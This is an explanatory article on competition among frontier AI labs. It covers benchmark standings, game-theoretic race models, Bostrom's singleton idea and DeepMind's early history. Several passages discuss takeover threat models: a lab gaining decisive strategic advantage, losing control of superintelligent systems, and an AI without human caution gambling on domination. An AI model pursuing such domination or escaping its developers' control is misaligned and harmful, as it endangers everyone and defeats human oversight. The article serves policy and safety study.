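# Race dynamics among frontier AI labs and the case for a single dominant lab

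## What frontier labs are and why their competition is called a race

A frontier lab is a company that trains artificial intelligence (AI) models that are among the most capable yet built. A handful of companies, most of them American, are competing to build systems that could do most human work, and several of their founders think these systems could endanger humanity. "Race dynamics" usually means the pressure on each lab to move faster, or to take fewer precautions, because rivals might get ahead. Some of the founders once hoped to avoid that pressure by having one careful lab do the work alone.

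A lab makes a model, which is a very large mathematical function with billions or trillions of adjustable numbers called weights. Researchers feed it enormous quantities of text, images and computer code, and a training program adjusts the weights until the model predicts this material well. Further training rewards useful answers and finished tasks. The work takes data, skilled researchers and above all compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity needed for the calculations. The lab then sells access by subscription or by the token, a fragment of text a little shorter than a word. For Anthropic's best public model, Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* lists a price of $8 per million tokens that a customer sends and $40 per million that the model writes. Some developers, many of them Chinese, also publish their models' weights, and anyone with enough hardware can run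 these open-weight models.

Safety work also competes with capability work for compute. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of the competition, divides a lab's compute among serving customers, making models more capable and making them safer. All three use the same chips, so testing a model for dangerous behaviour leaves less time on them for training its successor. In the paper's illustrative baseline, half the compute goes to capability research, 5 percent to safety research and the rest to customers.

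The labs' stated goal is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual or economically valuable work. Definitions vary by lab. OpenAI defines AGI as AI that outperforms humans across most economically valuable work, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. *Against racing to AGI*, by the philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), uses a stricter definition, under which AI must match the most competent humans in every cognitive field. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in 2026, the company's leaders spoke openly of AGI's arrival, a claim that is much easier to dispute under the stricter definition.

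Superintelligence is a further step, meaning AI that is far more capable than the best people in almost every field. Alignment means making an AI system pursue the aims its developers intend. A system can be very capable but poorly aligned, and that combination most worries people who work on AI.

Recursive self-improvement is AI doing the research that produces more capable AI, so each advance can speed up the next. Gan models a lab going from the first AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, this takes 18 months in the model, with about 15 spent on the first half of the progress and about three on the second. Gan takes the 18-month figure from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and uses it as an illustration, not a forecast.

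### The labs and who leads

DeepMind is the oldest of the main labs. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded it in London in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014. Now called Google DeepMind, it makes the Gemini models. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, began as a nonprofit in 2015 and is now a privately held company controlled by a nonprofit foundation. In 2021, former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic listed on the stock market in late 2026. Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder, started xAI in 2023 and has since merged it into his rocket company, SpaceX. Meta, the owner of Facebook, has run an AI research lab since 2013 and now makes the Muse models.

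The leading developers in China include Alibaba, an internet company founded in 1999 that makes the Qwen models, and Zhipu, which grew out of Tsinghua University in 2019 and makes GLM. Moonshot AI, which makes Kimi, was founded in 2023, and the hedge fund High-Flyer set up DeepSeek the same year.

Anthropic leads in December 2026 on a widely used composite test, but the lead has been changing hands quickly. The test, an index run by the company Artificial Analysis, combines nine evaluations covering coding, science, office work and general knowledge. On 27 October Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 first with 58 points, OpenAI one point behind and Google's best model at 50. A day later Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported a new Google model at 59. In November Claude Fable 5.2 took first place with 65. Artificial Analysis' *Google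 continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) noted that by 18 November Google stood third with 61, behind OpenAI, even though it had released four models in seven weeks. The Chinese labs trail, with Moonshot's best model scoring 46 in the 27 October ranking, 12 points below the leader.

Other tests have different winners. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026), which used 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and finance. On Arena, a site where people vote between anonymous answers, Google held the top three places in the third week of November, while Meta came fourth and Claude Fable 5.2 seventh, according to *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary by the Chinese technology site IT之家. Commentators also disagree about the order. Parekh's newsletter scoreboard of 26 November, *AI* (2026),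 described a two-horse race with Anthropic and OpenAI neck and neck. Eight days later, Pejic's *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race* (2026) described OpenAI as "caught in a down-round trap", meaning that it faced selling shares at a lower valuation than before. Three American companies share the lead, and their order depends on the test and the week.

### Ordinary competition and a race

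The companies avoid the word "race" in public. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, says they are racing anyway, for AGI, self-improving AI, talent, the best models, and the best test scores. Much of that list would fit any industry. Phone makers also compete for engineers and good reviews, and few people worry about it.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use the word "race" more narrowly. They argue that a race has a finishing line, so there is no GDP race, because a country that falls behind can catch up later. In AI the finishing line would be a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for its holder to dominate everyone else. By this standard they concluded in July 2025 that no race to AGI was under way, because governments were investing little, researchers still moved freely between labs and countries, and many leading models were open-weight.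 However, they were thinking mainly of states, and companies can race without waiting for governments.

The index scores partly support them. Google led at the end of October, but three weeks later it was third, so being first has not yet brought a lasting advantage. Some fear that recursive self-improvement will change this. On Gan's schedule, a lab following the same path three months behind the leader would be only about halfway along when the leader finished, so a gap that customers barely notice today could become enormous. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that even this would give one party control over the rest, because rivals might steal the leading model or copy much of it by training on its answers, and the leader might lose control of its own systems. Labs may still race because they believe winning would bring that control, even if they are wrong.

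This kind of race differs from ordinary competition in two further ways. First, precautions slow a developer down. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, treat safety as a tax on capability, because checking what a model can do and releasing it in stages both take time. Second, if a lab lost control of a superintelligent system, everyone would suffer, including its more careful competitors. By contrast, a carmaker that skimps on brakes injures its own customers, pays damages in court and loses sales to more careful firms.

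Gan calls this second problem the hazard externality. With three equal labs, each takes into account only a third of the danger its speed adds to the industry but keeps the whole benefit of arriving early. In the model, three racing labs cover the 18-month path described above with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. A common rule setting the best pace for the three together would lengthen the path to 69 months and cut the chance to about 4 percent. Gan attributes about 65 percent of that difference to the contest to be first and the rest to the externality. The contest's share is 44 percent if the starting danger is 25 percent instead of 75.

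The 75 percent is an assumption from the AI Futures Project's scenario. Gan also tuned the strength of the contest until the model's labs chose the speed given in that scenario, so the contest's large role is partly built into the model. The direction of the two effects is more reliable than these figures. Wanting to be first and sharing the danger both push a lab to go faster than the labs would choose as a group.

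### Two games

Game theory can model the problem as a choice that two labs each make between being careful and hurrying. In the table below, the first number is the lab's payoff and the second is its rival's. Higher is better, and only the order of the numbers matters. The values come from Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's presentation of the case for racing.

| | Rival is careful | Rival hurries |
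|---|---|---|
| **Lab is careful** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Lab hurries** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If the rival is careful, the lab gets 3 by being careful and 4 by hurrying. If the rival hurries, the lab gets 0 by being careful and 2 by hurrying. The lab gets more by hurrying in both cases, and the rival reasons the same way, so both end up with 2 when they could have had 3. This is the prisoner's dilemma. Promising to be careful does not help, because each lab gains by breaking its promise whether or not the other keeps its own.

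Now change one payoff. Let a lab that hurries while its rival is careful get 2 instead of 4.

| | Rival is careful | Rival hurries |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab is careful** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **Lab hurries** | 2, 0 | 2, 2 |

If the rival is careful, the lab now does best by being careful too, so mutual caution has become stable. Mutual haste is also stable, because a lab that turns careful on its own still sees its payoff drop from 2 to 0. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag if they all stay in position, though any one of them can leave to catch a hare.

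*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that winning alone might be worth little to the United States or China, because a technology powerful enough to give its owner military dominance would also be powerful enough to provoke an attack before it was finished, escape its owner's control, or put the country at the mercy of the few people who ran it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's own revision lowers the reward for racing alone from 4 to 3, but the reward has to fall below 3 to give a lab a reason to stay cautious. At 3, a lab facing a careful rival does equally well by racing or being careful. It still prefers to race if the rival races, so the slightest doubt about the rival is enough to make it race.

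The games differ most clearly in how much trust a lab needs. Let *p* be the probability that the rival will be careful. In the second table, caution is worth 3*p* on average and haste is worth 2, so caution is the better choice once *p* is above two-thirds. In the first table, caution is worth 3*p* and haste 2 + 2*p*, so haste is better whatever the probability. *The Manhattan Trap* assumes a much wider gap, with 10 for each side if both hold back, 1 for each if both race, 2 for racing alone and 0 for holding back alone. With those payoffs, holding back is better once the chance that the other side will do the same exceeds one in nine. The paper therefore argues that inspections could be far from perfect and still keep an agreement together. In a prisoner's dilemma, inspections alone achieve nothing, because someone also has to punish haste or take the decision away from the separate labs.

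It is hard to tell which game the labs are in. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports on a 2026 petition in which lab employees wrote that "intense competitive pressure" keeps any one lab from slowing down alone, and the article treats this as a classic prisoner's dilemma. But that pressure would exist in either game, because slowing down alone is the worst outcome in both tables. Asking for a joint slowdown is also consistent with both, because players in each prefer slowing down together (3) to racing together (2). The games differ in what a lab would do if it were certain that its rivals were holding back, and no lab has yet been in that position.

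Whether firms race may also depend on how large the danger is. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any moment while safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate. When the more advanced firm gets ahead of that knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. The firms can race or pace, which means deliberately limiting how fast AI abilities advance without stopping development. Only racing is stable when the risk is low, both are stable when it is middling, much as in the stag hunt, and only pacing is stable when it is high. So purely selfish firms could restrain each other, provided that the danger is large and they recognise it. Secrecy makes this harder, because the longer a firm can hide what its unreleased models can do, the bigger the lead it can build before the other responds.

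Roussel and colleagues, writing about states, find that the temptation to cut corners is strongest when the two sides are nearly level. This is an uncomfortable result, given how close the leading labs are. They also describe a situation that the symmetrical tables leave out, in which the leader would gladly pause but the side behind sees an opportunity and continues.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a game in which hurrying earns more than being careful in every round. Hurrying earns 2.4 points rather than 1 when the opponent is careful, and 2 rather than 0.6 when the opponent also hurries. Over a whole game, two players who always hurry can expect 68 points each if nothing goes wrong, while two careful players can expect 59 each. But hurrying carries a growing chance of losing everything, and once that chance passes about 13 percent,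 the careful pair does better. Each player bears the risk of their own hurrying, so this result does not depend on harm to others. A lab that decides one release at a time could similarly find good reasons to hurry each time, miss the risk building up, and end up worse off.

This raises the question of whether one lab would be safer than several. In Gan's model, each additional lab makes the others race harder, as long as the total danger at a given pace stays the same. By the same logic, a single lab would have no contest to win and no rivals to share the damage, an intuition that theorists had begun to formalise by 2016. It could still go too fast, because the labs' payoffs don't include harm to people outside the company. Since several labs already exist, and investors and governments are urging them on, the more pressing question is whether they can slow down together.

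## Why one project looked safer: the theory, 2006 to 2016

The argument for a single AI project grew out of an older argument about world politics. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, suspected that a world of many independent powers might be unable to solve certain problems. He called the alternative a "singleton", borrowing the mathematical term for a set with only one member.

*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005), a short note that a journal published in 2006, defines a singleton as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". The agency can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, and it controls the major features of its territory, such as taxation. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, a superintelligent machine that nobody could stop, or even a moral code that spread everywhere and that people had good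 reason to obey. Bostrom had already explained in a 1998 email, *Singleton and programming*, that a singleton could contain many independent minds.

All these arrangements could solve global coordination problems. Bostrom's first example is arms races, in which each country arms because the others do and no one has authority over all of them. He also worried about extreme inequality if one state, elite or individual got superintelligence first and used it to harm everyone else or take most of the resources. That winner might form a singleton too, but Bostrom thought a singleton created beforehand could share the benefits more fairly.

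Bostrom acknowledged that a bad singleton would be harder to escape or reform than a bad state. When a state ruins its economy today, its people can emigrate, its neighbours can overtake it, and reformers can copy the neighbours' success. A singleton would have no neighbours, so none of this could happen. It might also last forever if surveillance and similar technologies let it stop every internal challenge. He still thought it more likely than not that life from Earth would eventually form some kind of singleton.

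### How large a lead would have to be

A singleton could form through a technological breakthrough. For example, an agency might get far ahead in AI and use its superiority to keep others from catching up. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom called such a lead a decisive strategic advantage and defined it as one sufficient for complete world domination, which requires much more than having the best product or even the strongest army.

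An online reading group on the book tested the definition on the atomic bomb in the discussion under KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014). One participant suggested that the United States could have dominated the world after 1945 by attacking Soviet cities before the Soviet Union had bombs of its own. Another doubted it, since the Soviet Union had already survived losing a large part of its territory, army and industry to Germany. KatjaGrace added that even if the United States could have dominated the world this way, a small group within the bomb project could hardly have done so. A private lab that hopes to win alone faces the same problem, because its country's government may have different aims.

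The United States did not try it. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* reports Bostrom's view that many of the things that hold people back in such a position would not apply to an AI system. Most people would refuse to stake everything they own on an even chance of doubling it, but an AI system without that caution might accept.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, argued in the reading group that whether one project could gain a decisive lead depends on speed. He noted that a team with a billion-dollar budget could become 10,000 times as productive and still account for only a modest fraction of the world's output. He thought a company that grew dominant through ordinary business was more likely to have its assets confiscated by force than to seize everyone else's. But if AI research suddenly became far more valuable than anything else, a company with 0.01 percent of the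 world's resources could end up with 90 percent. Christiano thought this unlikely but worth taking seriously. The argument for a decisive lead therefore depends heavily on recursive self-improvement or something equally fast.

### Spending a lead on safety

Even a lead that is far from decisive can be useful, because it gives a developer time to work on safety. The clearest version of this argument is in Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), which supposes that some of the work of controlling an AI system has to wait until the system is nearly finished, and that this work takes six months. A team nine months ahead of its rivals could do all of it and still be three months ahead, but a team two months ahead would finish it four months behind. By then a less careful developer might have launched its own system.

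Safety measures could also reduce performance. Bostrom imagines a safe system that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. A developer with a large lead could accept that for a while as it worked on better controls or persuaded others to hold back. In a close race, the same choice might mean losing the lead. The more developers there are near the frontier, the more likely it is that at least one will go ahead without adequate safeguards.

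Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add a reason that applies even if no one deliberately cuts corners. Safety researchers learn a lot by studying the latest AI systems and using them as assistants. If development runs twice as fast, researchers have half as long to learn from each generation of systems before the next one replaces it, so they know less when each new generation arrives.

Bostrom thought the possibility that several AI systems could keep one another in check was a weak argument for encouraging competition. He pointed out that competition among modern humans did little to help the other human species that once shared the planet with them. Systems built from the same published designs might also share the same flaw and so all fail together.

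### What Bostrom recommended

Bostrom's remedy for a race in *Superintelligence* is collaboration, and none of this theory amounts to a recommendation that one company should win. *Superintelligence 28*, the reading group's summary of his chapter, lists the benefits he expected: more safety work, slower progress, less damage from conflict, more sharing of ideas about safety, and a fairer division of the gains. He discussed an international project that would need extraordinary security, including almost complete isolation from the outside world. He also wanted collaboration to begin early, while nobody knew who stood to gain most from it. Since governments were not yet interested, he suggested starting with a principle that developers could adopt at once, that they would build superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity and in the service of widely shared ethical ideals.

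Bostrom's paper on openness does not endorse a private monopoly either. He feared that publishing code and scientific results would make the race closer, because rivals with the same algorithms would differ only in computing power and data. But he favoured openness about safety methods and developers' goals, and he wanted outsiders to be able to contribute to a project's safety work and supervise its plans. He also noted that a person could oppose a small group taking control of the future and still want the world to acquire a way of making decisions together. Demis Hassabis had a narrower hope, that DeepMind might do the work alone with no rival forcing the pace.

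The AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2015), in a review essay with the same title as Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, understood Bostrom to want heavy regulation, and perhaps to restrict advanced AI work to a small set of researchers with government approval. An isolated international project would look much like that from the outside. The policy researcher Miles Brundage, whose comments appear in *Superintelligence 28*, argued that a highly secretive project makes sense if AI will improve quickly once researchers find the right approach, but much less sense if progress is incremental and takes a long time.

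### The model in *Racing to the Precipice*

Bostrom argued that a close race is dangerous, but he didn't specify how close or how dangerous. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) turned his argument into a small mathematical model. It appeared first as a technical report and then in a journal in 2016. Most researchers who later modeled AI races either built on this model or explained why they departed from it.

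In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI system. Each team's capability, *c*, is a random number uniformly distributed between 0 and a maximum, *µ*. Each team then chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its system first. The only drawback of precautions is therefore that they slow a team down. A team with capability 0.7 and safety 0.4 scores 0.3 and loses to a team with capability 0.5 and safety 0.1, which scores 0.4.

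The winner's safety level is also its chance of success. If it wins with *s* = 0.4, it has a 40 percent chance of succeeding and a 60 percent chance of causing a disaster. A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins and succeeds, 1 − *e* if another team wins and succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. Here *e* stands for enmity, which ranges from 0, where a team doesn't care who wins, to 1, where it regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster.

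The maximum capability *µ* matters because safety always runs from 0 to 1. When *µ* is large, differences in capability usually decide the race, so a team gains little by skimping on precautions. A weak team can easily make up the difference by taking risks when *µ* is small, and near zero the only stable outcome is that no team takes any precautions. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest steering research towards kinds of AI in which risk-taking brings little advantage, though they admit that the technology largely determines this.

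The teams settle at a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone. The equilibrium depends on what the teams know about one another. The case is easiest to follow when every team knows all the teams' capabilities.

### The leader's choice, step by step

Suppose the leader is ahead of the runner-up in capability by *d* and has chosen a safety level *s*. The runner-up can try to overtake or stay behind.

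1. To overtake, it needs the higher score. That requires a safety level below *s* − *d*, so it must be less careful than the leader by more than the size of the lead.
2. Its safety level is its chance of success, and success is worth 1. Overtaking is therefore worth just under *s* − *d*.
3. If it stays behind, the leader succeeds with probability *s*, and this success is worth 1 − *e* to the runner-up. Staying behind is worth *s*(1 − *e*).
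4. The runner-up has no reason to overtake as long as *s*(1 − *e*) is at least *s* − *d*. Rearranging gives *se* ≤ *d*, or *s* ≤ *d*/*e*.

The leader wants to be as safe as it can while still winning, so it chooses a safety level of *d*/*e*, or 1 if *d*/*e* is larger than 1. Armstrong and colleagues give the same rule.

If enmity is full (*e* = 1) and the leader is ahead by 0.2, the runner-up could beat a leader with a safety level of 0.3 by choosing a level just under 0.1. It would then have nearly a 10 percent chance of success, which it prefers to watching its enemy succeed. To match a leader at 0.2, the runner-up would have to abandon every precaution, which would make disaster certain. So the leader chooses 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80 percent. A lead of 0.5 lowers it to 50 percent. If enmity is only 0.5, the chance of disaster is 60 percent with a lead of 0.2 and zero with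 a lead of 0.5.

The average risk follows from the average lead. If the capabilities of *n* teams fall at random between 0 and 1, they divide that range into *n* + 1 pieces, each with an average length of 1/(*n* + 1). The gap between the two best teams is one of these pieces, so the leader's average lead is also 1/(*n* + 1). With full enmity the leader's safety level equals its lead, so the average chance of disaster is 1 − 1/(*n* + 1), or *n*/(*n* + 1). That is about 67 percent for two teams, 75 percent for three and 83 percent for five.

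Armstrong and colleagues get their result by integrating over every possible lead. For *µ* no larger than *e*, their formula for the risk is 1 − *µ*/(*e*(*n* + 1)). Setting *µ* and *e* to 1 gives *n*/(*n* + 1), the same result as the shortcut.

These very high numbers come from setting enmity to its maximum and letting recklessness make up for any shortage of skill, so they are not forecasts. The useful result is the relationship between the lead and the leader's caution. In this model, the leader takes exactly as much care as its lead allows, even though it would always prefer to take more.

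### What the teams know

The paper also considers the case where no team knows any capability, including its own. All teams then choose the same safety level, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. A team that lowers its safety level by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*µ*. Winning instead of letting a rival win is worth *s* − *s*(1 − *e*), or *se*. But with probability 1/*n* the team would have won anyway, and it has made its own victory more dangerous by *ε*. The gain and the loss balance when *s* = *µ*/(*en*), again with a ceiling of 1.

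In the remaining case, each team knows only its own capability. A team of capability *x* chooses a safety level of *x*/(1 + *e*(*n* − 1)), up to the same maximum. The weakest teams are the most reckless because they have little chance of winning otherwise.

The formulas give the following chances of disaster when *µ* is 1.

| What each team knows | 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 |
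|---|---|---|---|---|
| No capabilities at all | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

Less enmity means less risk in every row. Ignorance is always the safest condition, because a team that doesn't know where it stands can't tell that a rival is close behind. Which of the other two conditions is safer depends on enmity and *µ*. At full enmity they are equally risky in the table, but if *µ* rises to 2, two teams that know only their own capabilities face a risk of about 33 percent, compared with 42 percent when everyone knows everything. At the lower enmity in the table, full information is safer.

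Adding teams raises the risk in all these examples, but Armstrong and colleagues found that it can make the race safer when teams know only their own capabilities and skill matters a great deal. With enmity at 0.5 and *µ* at 6, the risk is about 2 percent for two teams and 0.5 percent for five. Only weak teams take chances here, and the best of five teams is less likely to be weak than the best of two. The researchers did not think this justified splitting teams up, since the new teams would have to forget what they knew about one another. They advised building trust and encouraging groups to merge.

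By late 2026 the leading labs were somewhere between the last two rows. Public tests ranked their released models within days, but their unreleased models stayed largely hidden.

### What the model takes for granted about a lone team

The formulas need at least two teams, so they don't apply when *n* = 1. For a lone team, the answer comes directly from the payoffs. The team is certain to win, so its expected payoff is *s*, and it does best by choosing complete safety, which reduces the chance of disaster to zero.

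That is the strongest possible result in favour of a single project, but the model's assumptions guarantee it. The model assumes that complete safety is possible, that the team knows how to achieve it, and that the team loses nothing by taking as long as it needs. A real lab has salaries to pay and investors who want their money back. It may also be mistaken about what is safe, and having no rivals would not help with that. Gan relaxes the assumption about time by making later profits worth less than earlier ones. In that model, a lone lab would move at the same slow pace as several labs under a common rule, but some danger would remain.

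The model also counts every outcome as either a disaster or a success, with no possibility that a successful team abuses its power. Its results therefore don't reflect the danger of concentrated power, which became a central objection to later proposals for a single project. Yet at full enmity, the losing teams consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster. If they are right about the rival, some of the model's successes are catastrophes for everyone but the winner.

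In his comments on the book, Brundage questioned whether safety and capability trade off so neatly. He wrote that customers may reward careful companies, and that AI that works closely with people may have to be safe to be useful. A participant in *AI arms race*, an online discussion of the model, made a similar point about systems that have to be effective in the real world. This is plausible for everyday failures, which customers notice, but less reassuring for a system that works well until it is powerful enough to do serious harm.

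### Cooperation without a merger

Later models kept the basic conflict between speed and safety but changed other assumptions. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), by OpenAI researchers Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, treated safety as a collective action problem that separate companies might be able to solve. They thought that lost sales, lawsuits and regulation do less to keep products safe in AI than in most industries, partly because buyers can't easily judge how safe a complex system is.

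"The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development" lists five conditions that make labs more likely to cooperate. Labs trust one another, they gain a lot if all of them are careful, they lose a lot if none are, a lab that is careful alone loses little, and a lab that cheats on careful rivals gains little. The last four are the payoffs in a two-lab game, and trust is the probability that the other lab will be careful.

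So people could try to change each of these payoffs without merging any labs. If regulators or customers cut the reward for hurrying alone from 4 to 2, the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt, in which caution is the better choice once the chance that the rival will be careful exceeds two-thirds. If the labs also come to see a mutual race as more dangerous, so that its value falls from 2 to 1, a chance above one-half is enough.

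Askell and colleagues also questioned whether AI development has a finishing line that is worth reaching first. Arriving first is often not an advantage in business, since latecomers can learn from the leader's research and mistakes. And the race may never end, in which case companies are competing to stay ahead rather than to reach a fixed goal. But they cite earlier work showing that the leader in such a race has less reason to trade safety for speed as its lead grows, and that such races tend to produce one dominant firm. Bostrom's link between a comfortable lead and caution therefore holds even without a decisive strategic advantage.

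The finding about information holds up less well. In *Racing to the Precipice*, each team chooses its safety level once, and information about rivals can only alert it that one is close. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms keep adjusting their speed, so the leader can race a certain distance beyond what is known to be safe and then pause until either safety research or its rival catches up. This works only if each firm can see and respond to what the other is doing, so secrecy makes restraint harder in this model. Repeated choices are the more realistic assumption for labs that release a new model every few months and watch each other closely.

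### Whether greater danger stops a race

Enough danger would seem to force competitors to slow down. In Roussel and colleagues' model of two countries, a racer that wins has a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, while one that observes a moratorium has none. The loser of a safe race gets 1 minus the size of the winner's advantage, much like the enmity payoff in Armstrong and colleagues' model. If that advantage is small, losing a safe race is nearly as good as winning, and trying to win isn't worth a 15 percent chance of catastrophe.

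*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion. In standard investment theory, a firm facing a costly and uncertain decision should usually wait. But in the paper's model of a race to AGI, the players go ahead however large the potential catastrophe. The paper argues that states will dismantle their own safeguards if they think coming second would be infinitely bad.

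*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Below a critical number of firms, reaching AGI has a positive expected payoff for them. Above that number the expected payoff is negative, but the firms race anyway. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026) that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had stayed in the race, so it may as well take part and hope to win. This would explain why some executives warn that AI could kill everyone while spending billions on building it.

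These results conflict less than they seem to. The risk of catastrophe deters a player when its own restraint would make the catastrophe much less likely, but not when it expects the others to cause the catastrophe anyway. Deterrence has a reasonable chance of working between two firms that can watch each other, but it becomes much harder as each firm's contribution to the total danger shrinks.

### How many labs, and how open

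In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, dividing a fixed pool of resources among more firms raises both the total effort spent on speed and the chance that AGI, once it arrives, will be catastrophic. Mergers can therefore help. But limits on computing power do not always help in the model, because giving more resources to each of a few firms can leave them room for safety work as well as speed. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also see merit in a cautious public project, which could offer a safer route to AGI and encourage private firms to slow down.

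Gan also finds that catastrophe is more likely with more labs, in a case where the labs are separate and each keeps its own compute. With two labs, 11 percent of compute goes to capability research and the chance of catastrophe is 53 percent, compared with an assumed 75 percent for three labs. With four or five labs, the share going to capability research reaches its ceiling of 95 percent and the chance of catastrophe is 81 percent. On these figures, going from three labs to two would change the risk more than preventing a fourth from joining.

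The two economists' models support Bostrom's view on the number of labs, but Gan's model contradicts his view on openness. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, so none would have a reason to hurry. Each lab would also have to weigh the full danger its research added, because that research would advance all the labs together. In the model, this slows the labs to the pace they would have chosen as a group. Bostrom expected openness to have the opposite effect, because rivals would be so close together that no leader could pause without losing its lead. Gan accepts that keeping research private or delaying publication would bring the race back. Real labs have strong reasons to withhold their best findings, so partial openness seems more likely to have the effect Bostrom feared.

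The models also differ on what a single careful lab can do once it has rivals. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues conclude that if one firm makes a convincing commitment to caution, its competitors should slow down too. In Gan's model, the response depends on how large the prize for winning is compared with the rest of a lab's value. With the standard settings, rivals ignore a small slowdown and only partly match a large one, so one lab's restraint removes much less risk than a rule that binds every lab.

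## DeepMind's attempt to be the one lab, 2010 to 2019

Demis Hassabis wanted DeepMind to be roughly what the theorists had in mind, a single careful team with no close competitors. He had been the world's second-best chess player for his age at 13, then designed video games and studied neuroscience before co-founding the company. Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind, *The Infinity Machine* (2026), gives the fullest account of his hopes. Mallaby interviewed Hassabis, so the book may reflect Hassabis's side of events better than Google's.

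Hassabis shared the assumption that a "singleton" offered the best chance of safe AI, according to a passage of Mallaby's book quoted in *Book review*, a post on the forum LessWrong. He imagined gathering elite scientists in a secluded research centre to work only on safe superintelligence. One model was the secret site in New Mexico where the Manhattan Project built the atomic bomb. Another was the space station in the novel *Ender's Game*, where a gifted boy trains to fight an alien invasion. The idea came up occasionally in conversation and seems to have been more of a hope than a plan.

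This stretches Bostrom's term, because a secluded laboratory doesn't govern anyone. But if the best researchers all worked on one team, nobody outside it would be good enough to make the team hurry. The comparison with the Manhattan Project is also awkward, because that project belonged to a government, which decided what to do with the bomb.

### Why it seemed possible

Few people in 2010 were trying to build AGI, and few investors wanted to pay for it. DeepMind started with about £2 million, of which £1.4 million came from Peter Thiel, an early investor in Facebook. Elon Musk later put in $5 million. *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI* (Isaacson, 2023) says that Musk invested to monitor the company, after Hassabis warned him that machines might one day surpass people and dispose of them.

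DeepMind hired good researchers early, often in Europe, where the big American firms were recruiting less. Much of its work used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a score and learns which actions raise it. DeepMind's programs learned to play old Atari games this way. In 2016 its AlphaGo program beat one of the world's best players of Go, a board game much more complex than chess, about ten years earlier than most researchers had expected.

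DeepMind's strongest rival was Google Brain, Google's AI lab in California. Google owned both labs after it bought DeepMind in 2014. They still competed for computing power and prestige, but in principle one executive could tell either of them to wait. Armstrong and colleagues' model would class this as low enmity, where even a small lead lets the leader be cautious.

DeepMind always had competitors, however. Facebook was building its own lab, and the Chinese internet company Baidu was bidding against Google for researchers. Hassabis's hope depended on DeepMind staying so far ahead, and so attractive to work for, that these efforts wouldn't matter.

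### The sale to Google

Hassabis had always told his employees that DeepMind would stay independent, which he considered the best way to keep its technology from becoming dangerous. *Ego, fear and money*, a *New York Times* investigation by Metz, Weise and colleagues (2023), links his conclusion that he had to sell the company to a 2012 auction in which Geoffrey Hinton, a professor in Toronto, and two of his students invited companies to bid for their services. DeepMind soon dropped out. The three stopped the auction at $44 million, with the price still rising, and chose Google.

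Hodson writes in *DeepMind and Google*, a 2019 magazine article based on 25 sources, that DeepMind had plenty of cash and could have designed games to pay for its research. Mallaby, by contrast, describes a company short of money, according to *Book review*. Thiel had stopped investing by late 2012, Hassabis disliked raising funds, and Google could credibly promise enough compute. The accounts are easier to reconcile if DeepMind had enough money to continue as it was but too little to outbid the largest technology companies for people and chips.

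The founders required any buyer to agree that nobody would use DeepMind's technology for military purposes and that an independent board of technologists and ethicists would oversee any AGI. Metz and colleagues report that Facebook offered the founders more money than Google but wouldn't accept these conditions. Hassabis also turned Facebook down because its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, didn't seem to think AI mattered more than virtual reality or 3D printing. Musk tried to stop the sale to Google, and he and a friend spent an hour on a video call with Hassabis. "The future of AI should not be controlled by Larry," Musk said, meaning Google's co-founder Larry Page. Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for a reported $600 million or $650 million.

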